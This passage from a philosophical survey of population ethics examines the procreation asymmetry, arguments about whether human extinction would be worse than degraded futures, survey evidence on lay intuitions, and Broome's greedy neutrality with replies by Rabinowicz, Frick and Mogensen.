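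That reasoning works for one couple with a genetic disorder, but not for a whole population. If everyone in a tyranny declined to have children, there would soon be no children to adopt, so couples could not become parents at all. They would also face the despair and loss of purpose that Finneron-Burns counts among the reasons against extinction. Contractualists assess principles by what would happen if people generally followed them, and a principle requiring universal childlessness would impose a very heavy burden. The people of Oppressed could reasonably reject it, even if each could also complain about the conditions of her own life.

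Finneron-Burns also warns that saying parents acted wrongly in creating a child does not imply that the child's life has less value, or that the world is worse because the child exists. So even a contractualist who condemned every birth in Oppressed and nothing about Empty would not thereby rank one above the other. The ranking also requires the premise that each wrong done to the people in a future makes that future worse.

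### How serious a wrong has to be

Suppose someone accepts that premise and gives each person in Oppressed a complaint of strength *k* for living under domination. On the same scale as the earlier tallies, Oppressed then scores 1,000 × *k*, against 0 for Empty, 4 for Mixed and 2,700 for Miserable. Oppressed ranks below Empty for any positive *k*. It ranks below Mixed once *k* exceeds 0.004, which corrects the odd result that permanent domination was better than one miserable life. If *k* exceeds 2.7, Oppressed ranks below even Miserable.

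Contractualists would not add complaints in this way, because they compare one person's objection with another's. But comparing only the strongest complaint in each future produces a stranger order, in which Mixed is worse than Miserable, because the one victim in Mixed is at −4 and nobody in Miserable is below −3. No contractualist defends this ranking, and it suggests that a method for comparing principles cannot easily be used to compare futures.

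The larger problem is that people everywhere violate one another's rights. Almost every child will suffer a theft, a broken promise or an unfair punishment, and parents know this before they conceive. Suppose 1,000 people live at +6 without tyranny, and each has a complaint of strength 0.1 about such wrongs. Their future scores 100, while Empty still scores 0. If any foreseeable violation made it wrong to create a person, having children would almost always be wrong, and Empty would rank above every realistic future.

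A threshold would stop this slide. If complaints weaker than 1 did not count, for instance, the petty wrongs would no longer affect the score, but domination still would as long as *k* was at least 1. Kavka's restricted life works like a threshold, since it requires a serious deficiency in something that usually makes life valuable. So does a proposal by Frances Kamm, which Finneron-Burns discusses. Kamm suggests that people should not create a child at will without good reason to expect that it will have certain "minima", meaning some number of years with some degree of health and welfare. These minima lie well above the point where life is barely worth living. Kamm's list does not include freedom from domination, but it could be added.

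Finneron-Burns rejects fixed thresholds because they ignore what parents would lose by not having a child. She imagines Sally, who already has a child, and Theresa, who has none. Any child either woman had now would have a life just short of sufficiently good. Theresa would lose far more by remaining childless, so she might be justified in having a child when Sally is not. The stronger the child's complaint would be, the stronger the parents' reasons must be. Finneron-Burns leaves open the possibility that avoiding some burdens, such as painful and involuntary sterilisation with no chance of adopting, could justify creating even a child with a very bad life. Woodward argues that a net benefit does not erase a violation, but he does not specify how grave a foreseen violation must be to count decisively against conception. Parfit would let some of the victims decide for themselves, by waiving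 their rights or refusing to.

Kazez proposes a useful test for principles in this area: they must not condemn enslaved Americans for having children. A threshold based only on how the child will live has trouble passing this test. An enslaved couple's son may have a life just as restricted as that of Kavka's slave child, and both couples know this in advance. But Kavka's couple arrange their son's enslavement and profit from it, while the enslaved parents want a family in spite of a wrong that someone else is doing to all of them. Forgoing children would add to what slavery has already taken from them.

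If the same distinction applies in Oppressed, most births there do not wrong anyone. The exceptions are births that the rulers arrange to supply themselves with subjects, because those children can complain about why they were created as well as how they live. Ranking Oppressed below Empty because of the other births would mean treating the rulers' wrongs as a reason against the existence of the people they oppress.

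## The extinction thought experiment and the intuitions behind it, 2004 to 2022

Many philosophers reject the procreation asymmetry because it seems to favour extinction even when almost everyone in the future would be happy. Sikora argued along these lines in 1978, and Nils Holtug made the argument more precise in "Person-affecting Moralities" (2004). Later writers have asked whether readers dislike the conclusion because happy lives have value or because the example makes them think of something else.

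### Holtug's last generation

In a case Holtug calls the Problem of Extinction, only a few people remain on Earth. They can have children and eventually fill the world again, or have none and let humanity end. They will be equally happy either way. If they have children, billions of people will live, and a few of them, say one in 100,000, will be miserable.

The miserable lives make the repopulated world worse, and according to the asymmetry the happy lives make it no better. The last generation fares equally well in both outcomes, so extinction seems better. Holtug finds this "pretty counterintuitive, to say the least". His inference assumes that a bad change and a neutral change are bad together, which some defenders of the asymmetry deny. One can also accept the inference and question the intuition against its conclusion.

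Holtug's proportion of miserable people is a hundredth of that in Mixed. At that proportion, 100,000 people in a population of ten billion would be miserable. At the welfare levels of Mixed, +6 and −4, the population's total welfare would be just under 60 billion. Under the additive asymmetry, the same world would score −400,000, and extinction would score 0.

Holtug also assumes welfarism, the doctrine that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. He thinks readers who reject welfarism can still accept his rankings, because his outcomes differ only in welfare. Knutsson, who quotes these passages, replies that the outcomes also differ in whether the human species survives. A reader who thinks extinction is worse could therefore give up welfarism and keep the asymmetry.

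### What else the example brings to mind

Meacham made this kind of reply in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* in 2012, while defending a harm-minimising theory that includes the asymmetry. He argues that the extinction case prompts feelings about a "right to procreate" and the value of the species, as well as assumptions about what the last people want and how childlessness would affect them. None of these bears on whether happy lives add value.

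Knutsson extends the list to traditions, cultural diversity, accumulated knowledge, and great works of art and architecture. He compares people who want humanity to survive with environmentalists, who may want an animal species to survive without thinking that each extra animal improves the world. Mogensen cites G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick for the similar idea that humanity is a valuable thing that people have reason to conserve, whether or not it is good to increase the number of flourishing lives.

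Holtug tried to exclude some of these influences by making the last people equally happy whatever they choose, but readers may not be able to imagine that. Roberts has the same doubt about Jonathan Glover's case, in which a pill gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them all infertile. She finds it hard to believe that people would be better off if they couldn't have babies or enjoy anyone else's.

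The value of the species can explain the reaction to Holtug's case, but it causes a problem when we also rank bad futures. Suppose human survival adds a fixed amount of value, whatever the future is like. That amount would have to exceed 400,000 to outweigh the misery in Holtug's world of ten billion. But Miserable scores only −2,700 on the additive asymmetry, so adding the same amount would place it well above Empty, even though nine in ten of its people have lives not worth living. A defender could avoid this by making the value of survival depend on how well people live, but would then have to explain why good lives can raise the value of survival when they add no value themselves.

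Meacham also doubts that the argument applies to realistic choices. Having a child affects many other people, sometimes for the worse, but so does remaining childless, and he sees no reason to expect more harm from having the child. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that a particular couple should never have children, but it does not help with Holtug's case, in which nobody remains to suffer the side effects of a decision to stop having children.

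### Cases that hold extinction fixed

To avoid these complications, Meacham imagines a deity choosing between two worlds. Both are full of well-off people who will "propagate indefinitely", but one also contains two extra people. One of them is as happy as we like, while the other has a life just short of being worth living. Asymmetric theories imply that the deity should leave the pair out, and Meacham no longer finds this wrong.

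His example keeps humanity alive in both worlds, but it also changes the ratio of happy to miserable people. Holtug's world has 99,999 happy people for each miserable one, while the deity's pair has one of each. Someone who gives considerable weight to happy lives might still think it unfair to make one person miserable so that one other can be ecstatic. The pair would also join a world that already has plenty of happy people, so adding one more may seem to matter little.

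Knutsson proposes two cases in which humanity goes extinct in both outcomes. In Extinction Sooner or Later, about a hundred people remain. They can either stay childless or have children whose line will end after ten generations because nobody wants to reproduce. Everyone has a good life, and the extra generations produce no great art or substantial new knowledge. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström, who saw no great difference between ten further happy generations and a hundred. Knutsson admits that readers may still care about the species or its traditions lasting longer.

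In Extinction of Fewer or More, humanity also lasts equally long in both outcomes, for ten more generations, but the population is 100 in one and 200 in the other. Every life is again good. A reader who doesn't think the larger population is in any way better accepts neutrality, at least in this case.

Neither of Knutsson's cases includes a miserable person, so they test only half of what troubled Holtug. To test the other half, suppose the smaller population has 1,000 people over the ten generations, all at +6, and the larger one has those people plus the 1,000 people of Mixed. The larger population has more total welfare (11,990 rather than 6,000) but a lower score on the additive asymmetry (−4 rather than 0). Readers who prefer it cannot be reacting to the loss of the species, because humanity dies out at the same time either way.

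### Whether larger numbers bring the problem back

Knutsson also suggests changing the deity's choice so that the extra people are 100,000 who are well off and one whose life is not worth living. The additive asymmetry still favours leaving them out, and would even if 100 billion were well off. A defender therefore needs this verdict to seem acceptable at every ratio, so Meacham's reaction to a single case does little to settle the matter.

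McMahan's "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation" (2024) describes a case with larger numbers, in which people can populate a distant planet with a very large number of humans. It is statistically certain that many would have lives well worth living and that a much smaller number would have bad lives. McMahan argues that the asymmetry forbids populating the planet, and he takes this as a reason to reject the asymmetry. Roberts, who defends the asymmetry, says the prohibition "seems suspect, even to my hardened ears". Humanity's survival need not be at stake here, so concern for the species can't be the whole source of her discomfort.

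Roberts responds by looking at the choice from the position of each person who might live on the planet. Each would have a very high chance of a good life and a small chance of a miserable one. She compares this with a parent whose child will have a lifetime welfare of zero unless the parent takes a gamble. The gamble would probably raise the child's welfare greatly but might leave it far below zero. The parent may take it, and she thinks people may populate the planet for the same reason. On this account, each person's own prospects justify the risk to that person, so the happiness of some people doesn't compensate for the misery of others.

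Meacham makes a similar suggestion about Holtug's case. A child with a one-in-100,000 chance of a life at −4, and otherwise one at +6, has an expected welfare of 5.9999. On a theory that measures harm by expected welfare, having that child does no harm. But both replies concern what people may do. Roberts still ranks the planet with its miserable inhabitants below the planet with nobody on it, and thinks this is correct. By the same reasoning, people might be permitted to bring about Mixed even though Empty is better. This makes the asymmetry much less troubling as a guide to action, but it doesn't answer Holtug's complaint about the ranking of outcomes.

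Roberts denies that large numbers could reverse the ranking. She asks whether a parent who lets a two-year-old's welfare fall from 10 to 0 could make up for it by having twenty more happy children. If twenty would not be enough, she doubts that any number would be. Most people would probably agree with her about the two-year-old, but their reason may be that the parent is mistreating a dependent child. Helping twenty other existing children would not obviously excuse the mistreatment either, yet nobody concludes that helping them has no value.

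### How bad extinction seems to the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested some of these reactions in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by adapting Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

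They ran the experiment with 1,251 British and 855 American participants and varied the description between groups. The figures below show what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read | British sample | US sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
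| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survival would lead to a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The sterilisation group comes closest to Holtug's case, because nobody dies. Most participants in this group still did not find the complete end of humanity uniquely bad, and in the American sample the difference from the first group was not statistically significant. Sterilisation by catastrophe differs from a free choice to stop having children, because it takes away the ability to have children from people who may badly want them.

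The last row seems to count against neutrality, because participants cared more about extinction when they expected future people to flourish. However, this group also read that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever" if everyone died. Knutsson's worry therefore applies to the experiment too, and we cannot tell from the figures whether participants were concerned about happy lives or about culture. The experiment also had no group that read about a bad future.

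Later surveys suggest that both concerns matter to people. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Between 66 and 70 per cent said bad, 7 to 9 per cent said good, and the rest said neither. The reasons for thinking it bad that drew especially strong support were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Most participants had pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average participants thought extinction would be bad even without it.

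### Adding happy and unhappy people

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total, provides more direct evidence about the asymmetry. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how the world would change if one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person were added (1 = much worse, 4 = equally good, 7 = much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding the happy person and 3.08 for adding the unhappy person. These ratings are about equally far from the midpoint, whereas the asymmetry predicts a rating of 4 for adding the happy person.

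A second experiment, with 369 participants, varied the size of the existing world. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it held ten billion neutral people. Adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 in the empty world and 3.14 in the populated one. Participants responded less strongly to both kinds of addition when the world was populated. This may help to explain Meacham's reaction to the deity's choice, since his extra pair joins a populated world.

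Caviola and colleagues also tested larger numbers by asking 789 people to choose between civilisations that differed only in size. With happy populations, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. With unhappy populations, they always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Some participants worried about overcrowding, although the researchers had told them that there would be none and no shortage of resources. The results give some support to the idea that extra happy people matter less as a population grows, but not to the claim that they never matter.

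Other experiments in the series come closer to comparing Empty with a degraded future. The researchers described a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy and the rest extremely unhappy, as if under torture. They asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. Participants who judged populations answered 76 per cent on average. When the happiness and unhappiness were mild and the researchers stipulated that they were equally intense, the average fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51 per cent.

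Under the additive asymmetry, the answer should be 100 per cent, because a single unhappy person makes the world worse than nothing. Mixed easily meets the participants' average standard, with 99.9 per cent of its people above zero, while Miserable falls short with 10 per cent. The comparison is rough because the lives in those futures combine happiness and suffering in amounts that the experiments did not use.

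People seem to want a higher ratio of happy to unhappy people when they have to create the world themselves. In preliminary studies by Caviola and colleagues, participants required an average of roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a population, according to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, a paper from the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group. This requirement is still far weaker than the additive asymmetry, and both Mixed and Holtug's world would satisfy it.

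### How far the surveys bear on the theory

The surveys weaken one argument for the asymmetry, the appeal to common sense. McMahan granted in 1981 that both halves of the asymmetry accord with common sense, and philosophers often treat neutrality about happy lives as the obvious starting point. But these participants did not accept neutrality as a claim about which worlds are better. The economist Dean Spears found something similar in a 2019 study that Caviola and colleagues describe. He asked whether a couple deciding whether to have another child should treat the child's future happiness or suffering as morally relevant. Nearly 75 per cent thought both were relevant, and 15 per cent thought only suffering was.

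These answers do not show that people believe in a duty to create happy children, because someone can think that a happy child makes the world better and that her parents were free not to have her. Caviola and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to later research. David Reinstein, who summarised two commissioned evaluations of their paper for the Unjournal, calls the paper a strong start but wants follow-up work before anyone draws confident conclusions about what people in general believe.

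Even a well-established intuition may be a poor guide to the truth. In another of the experiments, about half of the 482 participants compared a population of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with one that had another 1,000 people at −90. They tended to prefer the larger population, apparently because its average was higher. But when the researchers asked about the general principle, participants thought it was bad to add unhappy people to raise an average. A philosopher who rejected the asymmetry simply because most participants disagreed with it would also have to accept that adding a thousand people in near-maximal agony can be an improvement. A defender who, like Vetter, never claimed that the theory would agree with common sense can accept all of these results without giving it up.

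The surveys are more useful for testing explanations of an intuition, as Meacham and Knutsson try to do. If people stopped objecting to Holtug's conclusion once culture and the species survived in both outcomes, the objection would be much weaker. The experiments on adding one person come close to such a test, and participants in them still valued the happy life. But none of these researchers asked people to choose between extinction and a lasting tyranny. Their unhappy worlds contain misery without domination, so the answers don't indicate whether people would rank Empty above Oppressed, where every life is worth living and nobody is free.

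## Whether good lives can offset bad ones without adding value, 2004 to 2023

In Holtug's case, extinction ranks as better only if the happy lives do nothing to offset the miserable ones. The asymmetry seems to guarantee this because it treats a happy life as neutral, but "neutral" has more than one meaning. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), John Broome showed that on one natural meaning, adding a happy person can cancel a bad change without itself being good. Broome took this as a reason to give up neutrality, but Mogensen and others have used it to defend the asymmetry against Holtug.

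Broome reluctantly gave up the idea that the existence of extra people is neither good nor bad in itself. He finds it attractive and thinks people rely on it constantly. When engineers make a road safer, for instance, some of the people they save go on to have children, and in time the descendants far outnumber the people saved. Economists who put a value on road safety count the lives saved but routinely leave out the descendants. Broome thinks they can justify this only by assuming that the idea is true.

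### Why an added life cannot leave value exactly equal

On the simplest reading of neutrality, a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without her. Mogensen presents Broome's objection to this reading using lists in which each position gives one person's lifetime welfare. The first person has a welfare of 5 in all three of the outcomes (5, none), (5, 5) and (5, 6). The second person does not exist in (5, none) and has a good life in the other two.

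If adding a good life leaves value exactly equal, then (5, 5) and (5, 6) are both exactly as good as (5, none), and therefore exactly as good as each other. But (5, 6) is clearly better than (5, 5), because the same people exist in both, and in (5, 6) one of them is better off and nobody is worse off. Broome calls the rule behind this judgment the principle of personal good.

The additive asymmetry makes exactly this mistake, because it gives (5, 5) and (5, 6) the same score.

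Broome concludes that adding a person can leave value exactly equal at no more than one level of welfare. But most people are intuitively neutral about adding a wide range of lives, from fairly modest ones to very good ones, which Broome calls the neutral range. He allows that the range might have an upper limit, since some people think that adding an extremely good life improves the world.

To keep a range, we have to deny that two outcomes are equally good whenever neither is better. Philosophers already say this about some hard choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who desperately needed him, and escaping to Britain to join the Free French. Plausibly, neither option was better, but they weren't equally good. Broome calls such options "incommensurate", and many writers call them "incomparable".

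Neutrality then means that an outcome with an added good life is neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as the original. Both (5, 5) and (5, 6) are incomparable with (5, none), but (5, 6) can still be better than (5, 5) without contradiction, because two outcomes that are incomparable with a third can be comparable with each other.

### A neutral change that cancels a bad one

Broome found a further problem with this reading. In Mogensen's version the outcomes are (5, none), (5, 1) and (4, 4).

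The outcome (4, 4) seems better than (5, 1). The same two people exist in both, but (4, 4) has a higher total and is perfectly equal. Economists call the principle behind this judgement "non-antiegalitarianism". Under it, a perfectly equal outcome is better than another with the same people and a lower total, other things equal. One can accept this principle without being a utilitarian or giving equality special weight.

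Neutrality implies that (5, 1) is not worse than (5, none), because the only difference is an extra person with a life worth living. But if (5, none) were better than (4, 4), it would also be better than (5, 1), since (4, 4) is better than (5, 1). So (5, none) is not better than (4, 4).

This is surprising because (4, 4) differs from (5, none) in only two ways. The first person loses a unit of welfare, which is bad, and a second person comes to exist, which is supposedly neutral. Yet the two changes together are not bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

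Broome thinks greedy neutrality is useless for the purposes that made neutrality attractive. He estimates that global warming will kill hundreds of thousands of people a year and tens of millions in all. It will also change how many people ever live, because people who die early have fewer children and vast migrations affect the size of populations. If neutrality simply let us ignore this change in numbers, we could say that global warming is bad because of the deaths. But under greedy neutrality, the change may cancel the badness of the deaths, whether the population rises or falls. Broome finds it absurd that global warming, along with most policies that affect birth rates, would then be neither good nor bad on the whole.

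### The decomposition principle and its critics

Broome's objection assumes that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall, which Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. The principle is hard to deny in the abstract, but it conflicts with neutrality and the judgment that (4, 4) is better than (5, 1). Broome keeps the principle and rejects neutrality.

He instead proposes a single neutral level of welfare, which he leaves vague. A future's value is the sum, over everyone who lives in it, of their welfare minus the neutral level, so a person below that level reduces the total. The table applies this formula to the further people in the four futures at three possible neutral levels.

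| Neutral level | Mixed | Oppressed | Empty | Miserable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5,990 | 2,000 | 0 | −1,900 |
| 3 | 2,990 | −1,000 | 0 | −4,900 |
| 6 | −10 | −4,000 | 0 | −7,900 |

Mixed always ranks above Oppressed, and Oppressed above Miserable, but the position of Empty depends on the neutral level. With a neutral level of 0 the formula is total utilitarianism, but with a level of 6 even Mixed falls just below Empty. So giving up neutrality does not settle whether extinction would be worse. Frick (2017) notes in *On the Survival of Humanity* that Broome suspects extinction would be very bad but thinks population ethics needs much more work before anyone can be sure.

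A neutral level above zero has a serious problem of its own. If the level is 3, adding one person at −4 lowers the total by 7, while adding eight people at +2 lowers it by 8, so it would be better to create the one miserable person than eight people with lives worth living. Population ethicists call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. A level of zero avoids it but brings back the repugnant conclusion. Broome hopes that leaving the level vague will soften both problems.

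In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, argues that Broome gave up too soon because the argument from greed confuses two meanings of "neutral". A change might be neutral because it leaves the value of the world as it was, so combining it with a bad change should normally give a bad result. Or it might be neutral only in that, taken alone, it makes the world neither better nor worse. An incomparable change is neutral in this weaker sense. Because it does not leave the value of the world as it was, we have no reason to expect that we can ignore it when something else changes too.

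This reply explains how neutrality can be greedy, but it still implies, as Broome argued, that we can no longer set population aside when we evaluate roads or the climate. Broome later restated the intuition to exclude greed. In this version, an outcome that is worse for the people who exist either way is worse overall, provided that the added people are within the neutral range. Frick objects that this settles the dispute by definition, since the original intuition was only about cases where the existing people are unaffected.

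Rabinowicz also argues that Broome's theory handles large events no better. He compares an outcome in which two people exist at 30 and 40 with one in which both fall to 3 and a hundred other people exist at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the first outcome scores 68 and the second 204. If it is 3, they score 64 and 0. If the neutral level might be either, it is indeterminate which outcome is better. Rabinowicz doubts that this is any more credible than calling the two outcomes incomparable.

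Broome asks why an added life should be incomparable with its absence. Sartre's student faced a conflict between two different values, patriotism and love for his mother. An extra happy person involves no such conflict, because one outcome just contains more of whatever makes people valuable. Rabinowicz answers with a general theory on which one thing is better than another if people are required to prefer it. Where people may reasonably prefer either, the two are "on a par", a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. So added lives would be neutral if one person could reasonably prefer a world with them and another a world without them. Narveson likewise treated Smart's preference for a larger happy population as a matter of taste.

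Broome also objected that the neutral range surely has a blurred upper edge. It would then be unclear whether adding an extremely happy life near that edge makes the world better, but clear that it doesn't make the world worse. Broome argued that uncertainty about which of two things is better can't be one-sided like this. Rabinowicz borrows a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Suppose two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is a better speaker, and it is unclear whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but she is clearly not the worse one.

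Frick finds this answer convincing and also rejects the decomposition principle. He thinks welfare has conditional value, so it matters that people do well if they exist, but their welfare is no reason for them to exist. In his doctoral dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), Frick had already denied that the asymmetry leads to anti-natalism. Jacob Nebel also rejects the principle, though Mogensen notes that Nebel's grounds don't depend on Broome's example.

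### Mogensen's answer to the argument for extinction

Holtug infers that the whole population is bad because the miserable lives are bad and the happy lives are neutral. Mogensen points out that this inference applies the decomposition principle, which anyone who accepts the asymmetry has a strong independent reason to reject. The same reply applies to Sikora's argument about the miserable people in any large group, when that argument concerns value rather than duty.

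In Broome's example, a neutral addition cancels a loss to someone who exists anyway. To answer Holtug directly, Mogensen needs a case in which good lives cancel the badness of creating a miserable person. He adapts one with three people and three outcomes from a 2019 manuscript by Tomi Francis.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody added | 5 | none | none |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
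| One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mogensen judges that (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1). The same people exist in both, and Csaba's gain of 4 seems to outweigh Beom-seok's loss of 2. By neutrality, (5, none, none) is not better than (5, 1, 1), since Beom-seok and Csaba both have lives worth living there. If (5, none, none) were better than (5, −1, 5), it would also be better than (5, 1, 1). So (5, none, none) is not better than (5, −1, 5), even though (5, −1, 5) adds a life not worth living.

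Csaba's welfare counts only in the comparison between two outcomes in which he exists. The argument does not include the claim that his life makes the world better than it would have been without him. Narveson's slogan allows for this, because giving Csaba a welfare of 5 rather than 1 makes him happier without creating a happy person.

It also doesn't matter whether anyone could have given Beom-seok a life at +1. The outcome (5, 1, 1) serves only as a common point of comparison for the other two. The non-identity problem therefore does not block the argument.

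A critic can still reject the judgment that (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1), perhaps by holding that no gain to Csaba can justify pushing Beom-seok below zero. Non-antiegalitarianism supports Broome's step from (5, 1) to (4, 4), but not this judgment, because (5, −1, 5) is the less equal outcome. Mogensen allows for such disagreement, calling the judgment plausible and "at the very least, consistent with the Asymmetry". That is enough for his purposes, since Holtug claimed that the asymmetry itself makes extinction better. To reach that conclusion, a philosopher has to add a claim about how much misery outweighs how much happiness. Mogensen uses similar reasoning within a single life to challenge Benatar's case for anti-natalism.

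### Why survival may not come out better either

The asymmetry is easier to defend if adding good lives can cancel bad changes without adding value, a property called greed. But greed also means that adding these lives can cancel good changes. Broome and Rabinowicz both noticed this, and Mogensen applies the point to human survival in his 2023 report.

Suppose the welfare of two people could be (5, none), (6, 1) or (5, 5), where "none" means the second person never exists. Neutrality implies that (5, 5) is not better than (5, none). But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), because it is perfectly equal and has the higher total. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, none), even though it only gives the first person an extra unit and adds a life worth living.

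People who accept the asymmetry often prefer survival for other reasons, such as the value of humanity itself or of its art and knowledge. Mogensen agrees that they may do so if they don't expect too many bad lives. But neutral lives might also cancel these other values. The asymmetry would then imply that extinction is no worse than survival, even if all future lives were well worth living.

Mogensen's example involves a gain to an existing person, so he says only that the same could happen to the values of survival. To see how, suppose the people in Mixed produce art and knowledge worth as much as 2,000 units of welfare, for a combined value of 7,990. A future with the same thousand people at +8, but without that art and knowledge, has a value of 8,000, so it is better than Mixed. By neutrality, this future is not better than Empty, so Mixed isn't either.

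This reasoning works for any finite value of culture, but it assumes that enough extra welfare could make up for the missing culture and that the neutral range has no upper limit. If lives above +5, say, made the world better, then the people at +8 would make their future better than Empty and the argument would fail. But a theory with such a limit gives up the asymmetry for the happiest lives, and implies that their happiness is a reason for humanity to continue.

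"Would a World Without Us Be Worse?", a revised and abridged version of the report's chapter on population ethics, appeared two years later in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Despite the difficulty, Mogensen concluded that people should remain committed to humanity's survival while taking the arguments against it seriously, according to Qureshi and Wiblin's summary of their December 2025 interview with him.

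### Frick's appeal to the available options

Mogensen reports that Frick, in work published in 2022, no longer accepts that (4, 4) is not worse than (5, none). Frick argues that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on which other outcomes are available.

| Available outcomes | Frick's verdict |
|---|---|
| (5, none) and (4, 4) | (5, none) is better |
| (5, 1) and (4, 4) | (4, 4) is better |
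| (5, none) and (5, 1) | (5, 1) is not worse |
| All three | (5, 1) is worse than (5, none) |

The verdicts on pairs would be inconsistent if they came from one fixed ranking, because (5, none) would then be better than (4, 4), which would be better than (5, 1). Frick avoids the contradiction by changing the verdict on (5, 1) when all three outcomes are available. Choosing (5, 1) when (4, 4) is available treats the second person unjustly, and in Frick's view that injustice makes the outcome worse. If (4, 4) is unavailable, choosing (5, 1) wrongs nobody.

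The idea has roots in his dissertation, where he derives the value of outcomes from people's reasons for bringing them about. These reasons can depend on what other options are available, so he rejects the common assumption that adding an option never changes how two others compare.

Mogensen replies that the numbers could describe outcomes that arise naturally, with nobody in a position to choose. Then there is no set of available outcomes and no injustice, so Broome's argument that (4, 4) is not worse than (5, none) still works. Frick would have to say that (4, 4) is worse than (5, none) if somebody chooses it but not if it arises naturally. Mogensen sees no good reason for this difference. Frick's explanation for why (4, 4) is worse is that everyone in it is worse off than everyone in (5, none), and this is true however the outcomes arise.

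This objection is strong when the question is which future is better. An asteroid could bring about Empty without anyone choosing it, and people would still want to know whether that was worse than Mixed. Frick's approach is better suited to questions about what someone should choose. It also affects Mogensen's own argument, which uses Francis's case to combine verdicts on two pairs of outcomes into a conclusion about a third. If verdicts on pairs can't be combined this way, the argument fails, and a defender of the asymmetry needs another answer to Holtug. Frick looks for one in the value of humanity itself.

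### What greedy neutrality implies for the four futures

Mogensen's reasoning extends to the four futures if we assume that, when the same people exist in two outcomes, the one with more total welfare is better. This assumption is weaker than total utilitarianism, because it does not cover outcomes with different numbers of people.

Mixed is better than a future in which the same thousand people are all at +1, because its total is 5,990 and the other future's is 1,000. Neutrality implies that Empty is not better than the future at +1, because everyone in that future has a life worth living. If Empty were better than Mixed, it would also be better than the future at +1, so Empty is not better than Mixed.

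Podgorski's measure of complaints also ranks Mixed above the future at +1, though a victim-based theorist might object that this ranking sacrifices the one miserable person to the others. Of the thousand people, 999 would each have a complaint of strength 5 about being at +1 rather than +6. The remaining person would have a complaint of strength 5 about being at −4 rather than +1. The complaints total 4,995 against the future at +1 and 5 against Mixed. The ranking holds even with a strong priority for the worst off. If each unit below zero counted 1,200 times as much as a unit above it, Mixed would score 5,994 − 4,800 = 1,194, still more than the 1,000 for the future at +1.

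Mixed is not better than Empty either, because even if its one miserable person were raised to +6, the improved future of a thousand good lives would still not be better than Empty. Mixed and Empty are incomparable. This result avoids the embarrassing preference for extinction because of one bad life in a thousand, but it gives no reason to prefer survival. Rabinowicz admits that it is hard to know how to choose between incomparable options.

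Oppressed is also incomparable with Empty in welfare terms, since everyone in it is at +2. If domination also makes the outcome worse in a way that welfare doesn't capture, greedy neutrality can cancel that too, up to a point. Suppose the harm of domination is equivalent to losing 1 unit of welfare per person. Oppressed is then better than a free future with the same people at +0.5, and Empty is not better than that free future, so Empty is not better than Oppressed. If the harm is equivalent to 3 units per person, Oppressed is worse than any future in which the same people are free and have lives worth living, and the argument no longer shows that Empty is not better than Oppressed.

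The assumption alone does not rank Mixed against Oppressed, because different people live in each. Frick would extend it to populations of the same size. He judges (5, none, 5) better than (5, 3, none) because it does better by whoever exists, even though the second and third people never exist together. The same reasoning makes Mixed better than Oppressed in terms of welfare, whereas the additive asymmetry ranked Oppressed above Mixed.

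The same argument can't show that Miserable is no worse than Empty. Miserable would have to be better than some future in which the same thousand people all have lives above zero, but any such future has a positive total, and Miserable's total is −1,900. We can show that Miserable is not better than Empty, because a future with the same people all at +1 would have a higher total than Miserable and still would not be better than Empty. Neutrality about good lives leaves open whether Miserable is worse than Empty.

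To show that Miserable is worse than Empty, we need the other half of the asymmetry, the claim that adding only lives below zero makes an outcome worse. Suppose all thousand people in Miserable were at −1 instead. Their total would be −1,000, which is better than Miserable's −1,900. But this future would still be worse than Empty, because it adds only lives below zero. Since Miserable is worse than this future, it is also worse than Empty.

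The argument against Miserable is more secure than the defence of Mixed. Non-antiegalitarianism is enough to show that the future at −1 is better than Miserable, because that future is perfectly equal and has a higher total. Defending Mixed requires the more contested judgment that large gains to some people can outweigh pushing someone else below zero.

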